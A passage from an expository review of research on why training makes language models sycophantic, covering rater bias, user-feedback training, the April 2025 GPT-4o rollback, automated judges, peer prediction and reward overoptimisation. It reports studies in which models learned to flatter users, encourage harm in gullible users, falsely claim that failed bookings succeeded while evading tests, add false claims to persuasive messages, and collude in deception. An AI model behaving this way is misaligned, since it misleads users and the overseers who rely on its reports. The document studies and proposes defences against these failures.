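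$$r_A - r_B = \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the feature's weight. The fitted formula predicted 71.3% of choices in comparisons held out for testing, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer a rater chose, though an authoritative tone was a better predictor in some versions of the analysis. Raters were also more likely to choose truthful answers. No single feature changed the probability that an answer was chosen by more than about six percentage points, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.24. So raters mildly prefer agreement but don't generally choose flattery over truth, and the effect of this preference on a model depends on how strongly training magnifies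 it.

The last experiment compared answers that agreed with a user's false belief with answers that corrected it. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. A sycophantic answer argued convincingly that the user was right. To make these answers as strong as they could, the researchers told a model to deceive its reader and had a reward model pick the best of 4,096 attempts. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the sycophantic answer to a bare denial, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. That comparison is not very telling, since the sycophantic answer was a full paragraph and the denial was a single sentence. The reward model usually preferred a truthful answer that explained the mistake to the sycophantic one, but on the hardest misconceptions it preferred the sycophantic answer 45%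 of the time.

Crowdworkers, five for each pair, also usually preferred the truthful explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. This is better evidence for the judgement view than the error counts of Hosking and colleagues. The crowdworkers did not hold the misconception, so they had no belief of their own to protect. Their instructions also forbade them to look anything up, so saving effort on research can't explain their choices. However, the ban also removed the way a careful rater would normally catch such an error, and Sharma and colleagues admit that a few of the misconceptions may be true.

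### When agreement is the right answer

If a user says that Paris is the capital of France, a good answer agrees. A preference for agreement is harmful only when the user is wrong or has left out something important. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, separated these cases by using a language-model judge to label the validity of each user's claims and score how far each answer endorsed them. The judge's labels for whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority view of three researchers on 92% of 299 examples.

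For each dataset, the table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| Dataset and graders | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers in the role of user) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (real users) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
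| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Raters in HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues analysed, do favour agreeable answers, but much of that preference concerns claims that deserve agreement. The most common result in all three datasets was a tie. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that models flatter because raters generally prefer agreement. They also cite earlier work by Cheng and colleagues, who found that preferred answers were only slightly more sycophantic across four datasets.

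The margins do not control for length or detail, so some of the apparent preference for agreement may be a preference for other features of agreeable answers, such as these. Even so, the differences between datasets are hard to explain by a fixed human weakness for agreement. When the user was wrong on a moral or personal matter, annotators in Community Alignment, a project designed to study diverse values, slightly favoured the less agreeable answer, while Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured the more agreeable one.

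Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that raters who make no mistakes could still teach a model to flatter. If most users in a dataset are right, careful raters will mostly reward agreement, and the model may learn to agree in general instead of only when the user is right. To prevent this, the developer would need more examples in which the user is wrong, rather than better judgement from raters.

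### Users as graders

Chatbot Arena users vote on answers to their own questions, which may be why they were so lenient about invalid moral claims. Unlike a paid rater, a user who has just described a quarrel with his sister has a stake in hearing that he was right. Developers still have good reasons to train on users' judgments, which are free and measure whether customers are satisfied.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated this kind of training. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and used language models to play the users and rate its replies. After each round, they updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, an algorithm that learns from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead of comparisons between replies. The updated model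 then talked to more simulated users.

They built four settings:

- In therapy-like conversations, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use, violence or theft. The model learned to encourage them.
- Users with political questions liked replies that shared their opinions, and the model learned to agree with even the most extreme ones.
- When users asked for a booking, the booking tool failed, but they couldn't see the failure. The model learned to claim success, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway.
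- Some users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, because those who went ahead had a good time and gave its later messages higher ratings.

The harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds. At first, every simulated user rewarded it, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic for the therapy conversations. They therefore split the therapy users into a "gameable" group, whose background notes suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, and a group who made their own decisions. Only the gameable users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they made up 2% of users, the model learned to give them that encouragement while still giving everyone else suitable advice.

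A simplified calculation shows why a model can learn to target gameable users even when they are a small minority. If independent users approve only of sound advice and gameable users only of encouragement, a model that gives everyone sound advice gets approval from 98% of users, and one that encourages everyone gets it from 2%. A model that tells the two groups apart and gives each what it approves of gets approval from everyone. Training therefore rewards the model for identifying gullible users. The exact wording of the background notes did not matter, and the model learned to target gameable users even when the notes didn't call them gullible.

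Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. Williams and colleagues ran the trained models on the sycophancy tests of Sharma and colleagues and on a test for toxic language. The scores often differed little from the original model's, even when all the users in training were gameable, and did not differ at all when only 2% were. A test can detect this behaviour only if its questions contain the cues that trigger it.

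Two attempted remedies also had unwelcome effects. Mixing in safety data, up to three quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations but made the model look better on the tests. Using another language model to discard harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

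The researchers gave the simulated users a preference for harmful encouragement, so these results aren't evidence that real people reward it. The booking users didn't show poor judgement, since nobody could have known from the conversation that the tool had failed. The experiment does show that a preference with little effect on the average can still shape how a model treats the people who hold it, if the model can identify them. This makes the small average margins that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found less reassuring. Paid raters are safer because the model usually has no information about the rater who will grade it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

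### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with real users, though the flattery was general. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), the company wanted to make the model's personality more intuitive and effective, but users reported that it praised almost any idea and even supported delusions.

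OpenAI published its first explanation on 29 April. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's community forum, quotes a passage from it in which OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

OpenAI published a second, more detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. It explains that OpenAI trains on several reward signals at once, and that the balance between them shapes the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The account adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers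 and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's usual automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI put more weight on the users' reactions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem, because users who reward flattery in training will also reward it in a test.

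By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It said the update had flattered users and had also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which could pose risks to mental health.

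The company then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early.

The episode is the best evidence that users' approval can push a widely used product toward flattery. But the diagnosis comes from OpenAI itself, which called it an early assessment. The company did not publish a comparison between the update and a version without the thumbs-up signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from users' clicks and how much from the other changes.

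### Competing for an audience

Companies also want models that can win customers, votes or attention, where the whole aim is to be chosen by the audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, a Stanford University study, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. The audience was 20 characters played by another language model, GPT-4o-mini. They read two competing messages, commented on them and chose one.

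The simplest form of training taught the model to imitate the winning message. A second form, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments. The next table gives the results for text feedback, where the gain is how many percentage points above 50% the trained model scored in contests with its untrained version. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for false claims by comparing them with the original product descriptions, biographies and news articles.

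| Task | Model | Gain in contests | Messages with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. The rise was largest for Qwen on social media, where false claims nearly tripled. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different training methods. With text feedback, the 14.0% rise came with a sales gain of 5.9 points.

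Success and false claims did not always increase together. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but barely more successful, and Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. Training for approval pushes a model toward whatever the audience likes, and in most of these cases that happened to bring more false claims.

The audience was a model, so the results are weak evidence of how gullible people are. It was also given only the competing messages and could not check them against the facts. El and Zou ran one test with people, who chose the trained Llama's sales text over the untrained version's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This confirms that the pitches had become more appealing to people, but it doesn't show that the false claims made them so.

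### Sycophancy that raters did not cause

The main objection to the judgement view is that models may be sycophantic before any rater grades them, because the text and example answers they imitate first may already contain a lot of polite agreement. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. Some forms of sycophancy increased during that training, but others did not. When they used Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, two of the three forms they measured declined.

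Bhattacharjee and colleagues found further sources of inappropriate agreement. Placing a profile of the user just before the question increased it by about seven percentage points across 14 models, without any new training. They also trained a small model on grades from a language-model judge, with no human raters comparing its answers. The model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often when the judge's criteria stressed values such as empathy and social harmony than when the criteria played those values down.

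Sharma and colleagues reply that preference training could have removed sycophancy but didn't. If the reward model had strongly penalised it, reinforcement learning should have trained it out, wherever it came from. They also added a short exchange, in which the user asked for the truth, to the start of each conversation, and had the same reward model choose again from the same answers. Its choices were consistently less sycophantic. The earlier model could already produce these better answers, but the reward model hadn't chosen them without the added exchange.

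This is a good reply, but it supports only the weaker claim that raters' preferences help sycophancy survive training, while the objection is to the claim that they create it. The weaker claim may be enough for a developer, because correcting the grades could still remove a habit that the model picked up elsewhere. The GPT-4o update suggests a stronger role for raters' preferences, since flattery increased sharply after OpenAI changed the reward signals, but OpenAI changed too much at once to be sure.

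### Helping graders judge, or asking them later

If sincere raters make mistakes, the remedy is to help them judge better. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained, suitably paid raters and assigning several to each answer. They also found that raters who had first checked an answer for specific errors gave those errors more weight in their overall score. A developer could therefore ask raters about factual accuracy before asking which answer is better. Sharma and colleagues recommend assisting raters, for example with models that point out flaws.

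Combining several verdicts is less promising where raters share a bias. If each of five raters has a 40% chance of choosing a convincing falsehood, the majority chooses it only 32% of the time. If the chance is 60%, the majority chooses it 68% of the time. Voting therefore reduces errors that most raters would catch but increases errors that would fool most of them.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend improving the data by using more representative groups of annotators and by checking, before training, that the dataset contains enough cases in which the user is wrong and the better answer says so. This takes less effort than retraining raters, but someone must still judge which users are wrong.

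Developers could also ask graders for a verdict later, once they know how things turned out. A user who wrongly believes that he has a flight will thank the chatbot at first, then complain when he gets to the airport and learns the truth. OpenAI's admission that it relied too much on short-term feedback lends some support to this approach, as does the suggestion by Hosking and colleagues that developers measure how useful an answer proves in real conditions. But waiting delays the feedback, and many users will never give it. It can also be hard to tell whether the advice caused the outcome.

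The delay also has to be long enough. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, the users who were unsure about smoking gave their later ratings after acting on the advice. They had enjoyed themselves and the harm was still years away, so training on those ratings led the model to mislead them.

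## The view that automatic checks should replace human approval

If people judge an answer more accurately once they know how it turned out, a developer could leave out their judgement and reward the outcome itself. Silver and Sutton, two prominent reinforcement learning researchers, make the most ambitious case for this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert decides whether an action is good before anyone has seen its consequences. They prefer grounded rewards, which measure consequences such as a student's exam results or the strength of a new material. People can still supply such rewards. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, whereas an expert who has only read the recipe has to guess.

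Silver and Sutton's main argument is that human approval limits what a model can learn. If experts underrate a good strategy, a model trained on their marks will not discover it. Their example is AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs in a formal language. It started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks them. The checker accepts any valid proof, however odd it would look to a mathematician. AlphaProof became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

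The incentives view and the judgement view each add another argument for automatic checks. A program has no wage to protect and does not tire, so it runs the same check whether errors are common or rare, and flattery does not affect it.

### Reward without a reward model

*Tulu 3* (2024) gave this kind of training its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It works like RLHF but replaces the reward model with a function that gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and none otherwise. The method raised scores on school mathematics problems without lowering performance on other tasks. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), credits the method with removing the subjectivity of human preferences and the cost of collecting them.

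DeepSeek's results made the approach popular. In the preprint of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo and colleagues say that the key is hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, not large-scale human annotation. The model seemed to develop habits such as checking its own work without anyone demonstrating them, as Silver and Sutton's argument would predict. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), one researcher said that almost all reinforcement learning on language models that year might have drawn on R1 in some way.

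### From answer keys to open-ended judging

The automatic check that needs the fewest resources is answer matching, in which a program compares the model's final answer with a key. Comparing characters would reject "0.5" where the key has "1/2", so developers use algebra software to test whether the two are equal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists other tasks that a program can grade, including factual questions with an entry in a database and games that end in a win or a loss. It also lists formal proofs, where the program checks every step as well as the conclusion, but somebody must first state the problem in a formal language.

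Unit tests run the model's code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Programs can similarly check anything that leaves a record on a computer. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that operate software through the screen, where a program can check whether the model reached the right web address or completed a database transaction. In the booking simulation by Williams and colleagues, the model learned to claim success after the booking tool had failed. A reward based on the airline's records would not have reinforced that claim.

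Many correct answers can be worded in too many ways for a program to match. If the answer key gives a dose as "5 mg once daily", a model might write "one five-milligram tablet each morning". A language-model judge that has the key can recognize that these agree without any medical knowledge. Such a judge can grade short answers in medicine, law or history if an expert has written the key. It will repeat any mistake in the key, and it may reject a good answer that the expert did not think of.

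Longer advice has no single reference answer, so the developer gives the judge a rubric instead. The reward is then the number of criteria that the answer meets, or a weighted sum of them. The weights matter because, if a rubric gives one point each for the correct dose, a warning about kidney disease and a named source, an answer with the wrong dose can score two points and beat an answer that gives only the right dose. Writing criteria for every prompt is also a lot of work. Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI had language models draft a guideline for judging each pair of answers, and human annotators corrected the drafts for the most trusted part of the data.

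A judge with no reference answer or rubric can grade anything, but of the automatic checks it is the most like the human rater it is supposed to replace. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models to judge whether computer-using agents had completed their tasks. The judges saw screenshots of the agent's last steps and the agent's written account. When the researchers removed the account, 22.7% of the verdicts changed, compared with 5–7% when they changed which screenshots the judges saw. The most common mistake was to accept an incomplete task as a success. A judge that relies on the agent's account is easy to mislead, so the claim that machines can't be flattered is convincing for answer keys and unit tests but much less so for these judges.

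### What a judge learns from its own training

Like a human rater paid for overall accuracy, a language-model judge trained for accuracy can score 90% by approving everything if 90% of the answers in its training examples are correct. Suppose a warning sign, such as a figure without a source, appears in 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. Among 100 training examples, it appears in 8 of the 10 wrong answers and 18 of the 90 right ones. A judge that rejected every answer with the sign and approved the rest would be only 80% accurate, so training for accuracy teaches it to ignore the sign.

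With balanced data of 50 right and 50 wrong examples, the sign appears in 40 wrong answers and 10 right ones, so the judge now gains by rejecting answers that have it. But when it grades ordinary answers, 90% of which are right, it rejects 18 good answers for every 8 bad ones it catches. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much more harm a false approval does than a false rejection.

Overall accuracy would hide this choice, so Sun and colleagues report two scores. Success recall is the share of successful runs that the judge accepts, and fail recall is the share of failed runs that it rejects. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. A judge that approves everything has 100% success recall and 0% fail recall, so its balanced accuracy is 50% regardless of how many runs failed. On their set of difficult cases, where about 70% of runs are failures, a judge that rejected everything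 would be right about 70% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would also be 50%.

They then trained their own judge, OS-Shepherd. They collected many failed runs and had several strong models judge each run. They kept only runs with nearly unanimous verdicts, and balanced successes against failures. They first trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to imitate the verdicts and the written reasons for them. They then used GRPO to train it on failed runs that looked like successes. They chose runs that the model judged correctly on some attempts but not others, because GRPO provides a training signal only when results are mixed.

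| Test set | Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | Success recall | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| All cases | Fail recall | 59.9% | 86.0% |
| All cases | Balanced accuracy | 79.4% | 86.3% |
| Difficult cases | Success recall | 97.7% | 66.3% |
| Difficult cases | Fail recall | 14.1% | 57.6% |
| Difficult cases | Balanced accuracy | 55.9% | 61.9% |

The model became much less lenient, but on the difficult cases it also rejected a third of the successful runs. Much of the improvement there came from rejecting more runs, with a smaller gain in telling good runs from bad. Sun and colleagues found the same on three outside benchmarks, where fail recall rose but balanced accuracy stayed roughly flat. The judges that supplied their labels also tend to make the same mistakes, and keeping only unanimous verdicts does not remove mistakes that all the judges share. The main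 attraction is the low price. They estimate that the 51,200 verdicts needed for a modest training run cost about $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B and $2,300 with GPT-5.5.

Reward models trained on pairs have blind spots, though not the same base-rate problem, since every pair has one winner and one loser. To find these blind spots, Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI worked in repeated rounds, testing the reward model on pairs that people had verified, then searching a large pool for similar pairs and having language models label them. They fetched up to eight similar pairs for each one the model got wrong, but only one for a pair it got right with 90% confidence. They also found that among strong reward models, a higher score on RewardBench, the standard test, did not reliably mean better results on other tests. A developer who chooses a grader by its score on one benchmark may therefore get one that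 does no better on others.

Developers can also plant errors for a grader to find. They take a working program, change one line so that it fails, and record the line. A critic, a model trained to find faults in other models' output, is then rewarded for pointing to that line. This provides as many failures as the developers want, with exact labels. The training set must also include unaltered programs, and the critic must lose reward for false alarms, or it would do best by reporting every line as a bug. But planted bugs, like the errors planted for human raters, cover only the kinds of mistakes that somebody thought to plant. The critic may also learn to spot signs of tampering, such as a comment that no longer matches the code, which would not help it find bugs that a model writes by itself.

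### Peer prediction as a reward for models

Answer keys, labels and planted bugs all require someone to know what is right. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) try to do without that knowledge by adapting peer prediction, a method designed for human raters. Their version rewards an answer for helping a judge predict what other models answered.

Each round involves three models. The source is the model under evaluation, the target is another model that answered the same question, and the judge, which Qiu and colleagues call the expert, may be far weaker than both. The judge first estimates how likely the target's answer is, given only the question. It then reads the source's answer and estimates again. The source earns the difference between the logarithms of the two estimates:

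$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t)$$

Here $A_s$ is the source's answer and $A_t$ is the target's. If reading the source's answer raises the judge's estimate from 20% to 60%, the source scores $\log 3$, or about 1.1. If the estimate instead falls to 10%, the source loses about 0.7. An answer that leaves the estimate unchanged scores zero. The models take turns as source and target, and each model's score is its average as a source.

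The source can score well without agreeing with the target. Qiu and colleagues reason that someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will make mistakes, while someone who got it wrong is little help in predicting the right solution. The answers in their experiments typically include 300 to 1,000 words of reasoning, which gives the judge plenty of information.

They prove that honesty is an equilibrium under this rule and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward. The proof assumes that all the models, including the judge, assign the same probability to each combination of answers. "Honest" here means that a model reports the answer it privately arrived at, even if that answer is mistaken. If every model shares a misconception, each can report it honestly and help the judge predict the others' answers, so the theorem does not guarantee that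 the answers are correct.

A second theorem drops the assumption of identical beliefs, but it needs many participants and judges whose beliefs come from the same population. Let $I_0$ limit how much one answer can reveal about another, and let $L_0$ limit how far the models' beliefs differ. Let $K = (I_0+L_0)/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest gain from dishonesty that the designer will tolerate. If the number of participants and the number of judges are both at least

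$$16K\,\log\left(K+\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}\right)$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible answers, then with probability $1-\delta$ no model can gain more than $\epsilon$ by departing from honesty. For a question with four options, with $I_0$ and $L_0$ both at 1, $\epsilon$ at 0.1 and $\delta$ at 0.05, the formula asks for about 1,470 participants and as many judges. Smaller groups may also work, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Still, the training experiment used four participants and one judge, so its success is evidence about the method in practice and not a consequence of the theorem.

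In that experiment, Qiu and colleagues first made Llama-3.1-8B less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to repair it without an answer key. Four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from 85 fields. A judge with only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of the copies' size, supplied the predictions. The researchers paired the highest-scoring answer to each question with the lowest-scoring one and trained the damaged model to prefer the higher-scoring answer. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than asking a model to grade the answers directly, even when that model had 7 billion parameters.

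The method depends on a weak judge. If the judge can solve the problem alone, it hardly changes its prediction in response to the source's answer, and honest and deceptive sources become harder to tell apart. The next table shows how closely scores tracked the correctness of individual answers from models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of judge (parameters) | Correlation with correctness: peer prediction | Correlation with correctness: direct grading |
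|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations between a continuous score and a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, but that does not explain the negative correlations, which mean that correct answers scored worse on average with larger judges. A developer who has a judge about as capable as the models it grades would do better to ask the judge directly. Peer prediction is more promising for models that no available judge can match. Someone still has to choose the judge, and Qiu and colleagues suggest testing candidates on a few questions with known answers, which would still require a small answer key.

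Results also varied by subject, with a correlation between average scores and average accuracy across topics of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. But the method still worked when the deception came from ordinary training instead of instructions. Weak judges could also identify the model that Wen and colleagues had trained with RLHF and found to mislead people.

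Collusion is the largest gap, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. Their theorems cover the case where one model lies and the others are honest. When at least two of four participants were deceptive, a 7-billion-parameter judge gave the deceptive ones higher scores. A much smaller judge did better, but its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. In training, the participants may all be copies of one model, so they could learn the same deception without coordinating.

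### Limits that the holders concede

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says that the "only failure mode" of verifiable rewards is a solution that passes the check without being correct. But such false approvals are also what make human graders unreliable. Hu and colleagues are more cautious. They consider evidence from a computer's state easier to audit than preference labels, but do not assume it is complete, reliable or impossible to game.

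A harder problem is that automatic checks do not cover every task. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) concedes that rule-based rewards do not scale to complex tasks, and Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI say that simple rules often fail to capture complex human preferences. *DeepSeek-R1* says that a policy becomes more likely to exploit rewards assigned by a model as training goes on, but DeepSeek still could not avoid using them. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), in a passage added after R1 appeared, says the company trained R1-Zero with only rule-based rewards but brought back preference-based rewards in the last stage of R1, once the model could reason well.

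For tasks without a fixed test, Silver and Sutton propose a network that would choose and combine grounded signals to suit each user's goal, such as heart rate and sleep for someone who wants to get fitter. The network would adjust its choice according to how satisfied the user was. Human approval would therefore still guide the system, though the user would judge results instead of promises. Some of the grounded signals they list, such as sales and likes, are also forms of approval, and El and Zou's experiments suggest what a model may learn from those.

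Silver and Sutton accept that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They expect that people will have fewer chances to intervene when agents pursue long-term goals on their own, and that moving away from human data may make such systems harder to interpret. Real consequences also take time. A new drug still needs trials, and until they end there is no grounded reward for having designed a good one. Silver and Sutton welcome this delay because it may slow AI progress.

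## The view that optimisation magnifies any grader's bias

Human raters and programs both approve some wrong answers, though not always the same ones. On the optimisation view, that is enough to cause trouble, because training searches for high scores and every grader scores some answers higher than they deserve. The harder a developer trains the model, the more of those answers it gives, and a better grader can only delay this.

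### Why high scores attract mistakes

Suppose the true quality of a model's answers has a standard deviation of one point, and the grader's error is random with a standard deviation of half a point. The error averages zero over all answers, but not over the top-scoring ones, because an answer is more likely to reach the top if the grader has overrated it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula for how much of a high score reflects real quality. If quality and error both follow a bell curve, that share is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the two variances, here 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%. Answers that score three points above average are therefore only 2.4 points better on average.

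Random error of this kind wastes effort but doesn't make answers worse, because each extra point of score still brings 0.8 points of quality. Systematic errors do more damage. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons that a reward model learned from, it may reward length itself. The policy then writes answers longer than any that raters compared, where extra length no longer helps. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had seen this in related experiments, where trained models wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been preferable. They also described a worse case, in which the policy manipulates the grader. They thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do this, but warned that their results may not hold for models that can.

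The best argument for the optimisation view is that a developer can measure a grader's accuracy only on answers that already exist, while training moves the model toward new ones. A grader that did well on every test before training can therefore still misjudge the answers the model produces during training.

### How a slight preference grows

Shapira and colleagues analyse how optimisation affects a small bias. They begin with the policy described earlier, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the optimisation pressure.

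Imagine that a user makes a false claim and that raters choose an answer that agrees with it over one that corrects it 55 times in 100. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a reward gap of $\log(55/45)$, or about 0.20. That is a modest bias, slightly smaller than the largest effect that Sharma and colleagues found for any single feature of an answer. Suppose also that all agreeing answers have the same reward, and so do all corrections. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.2\beta}$:

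| Pressure $\beta$ | Odds of agreement multiplied by | Agreement, if the model starts at 20% | Agreement, if it starts at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 23% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 41% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 7.4 | 65% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 55 | 93% | 5% |

The raters are almost evenly split throughout, yet a model that usually corrected the claim ends up endorsing it nearly every time. Better raters would slow this down. If they chose agreement only 51 times in 100, the model would still reach 41%, but at a pressure of 25 instead of 5.

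The last column shows that a model that is almost certain of its answer barely moves, except under very strong pressure. The reason becomes clear from the general result, which Shapira and colleagues prove for any behaviour that can be measured in an answer. Let $g$ be 1 if the answer agrees with the false claim and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\left(g,\,e^{\beta r}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[e^{\beta r}\right]}$$

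The left side is the change in the rate of agreement. The covariance on the right is positive if, among the starting model's answers, those that agree tend to have larger weights $e^{\beta r}$. The denominator is always positive, so the sign of the covariance determines whether agreement rises or falls.

For a yes-or-no behaviour, the covariance equals $p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)$, where $p$ is the starting rate of agreement, $m_1$ is the average weight of the agreeing answers and $m_0$ is the average weight of the corrections. At a pressure of 5 in the example, the covariance is 0.16 × 1.73. Dividing it by the average weight of 1.35 gives a rise in agreement of about 21 percentage points. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.16 for a model that agrees 20% of the time but only 0.001 for one that agrees 0.1% of the time. The bias therefore has little effect on questions where the model almost always gives the correction,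 and the most effect where it often gives either answer.

When pressure is weak, agreement rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. The rise is roughly $\beta\,p(1-p)$ times the difference between the two averages. In the example, agreement initially rises by about three percentage points for each unit of pressure.

Under strong pressure, comparing average scores can wrongly predict whether agreement will rise or fall. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1%, which are unusually charming, score 3. Corrections then average 1 and agreeing answers only 0.03. Agreement falls from 20% to 10% at a pressure of 1, but rises to 51% at a pressure of 3 and 88% at a pressure of 4, because the weight of the charming answers grows fastest. A developer who tested only light training would conclude that the grader had halved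 agreement. Shapira and colleagues construct the opposite case, in which a few very high-scoring corrections eventually overcome a drift toward agreement.

### Choosing the best of several answers

Keeping the best of $N$ answers instead of retraining has a similar effect. The change in agreement is then

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\left(g,\,U^{N-1}\right)$$

where $U$ is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than this one. Only the ranking of the answers matters, not the size of the gap between them. In the 55-to-45 example, every agreeing answer outranks every correction, so the chosen answer is a correction only if all $N$ answers are. Agreement rises from 20% to 59% with four answers and to 89% with ten, and a gap of 0.02 would have the same effect as one of 0.20. In practice the scores of agreeing answers and corrections overlap, which makes the shift smaller.

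### From raters' choices to a reward gap

Optimisation magnifies bias but doesn't create it, so any gap in learned reward between answers that agree with the user and answers that correct them must come from the raters' comparisons. Only mixed pairs, which contain one answer of each kind, can produce this gap. Shapira and colleagues prove that if the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the average gap equals the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer in mixed pairs.

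Because the result uses average log-odds rather than how often agreement wins, a few heavy defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 55% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 10% of the time. Agreement wins 50.5% of mixed pairs, but the average log-odds are −0.04, so light training would slightly reduce agreement.

Real choices never fit the formula exactly. Shapira and colleagues allow for this by subtracting an error term from the guaranteed gap. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model's predictions are off by one percentage point on average, the error term is 0.11. A measured bias of 0.20 would then guarantee a gap of at least 0.09.

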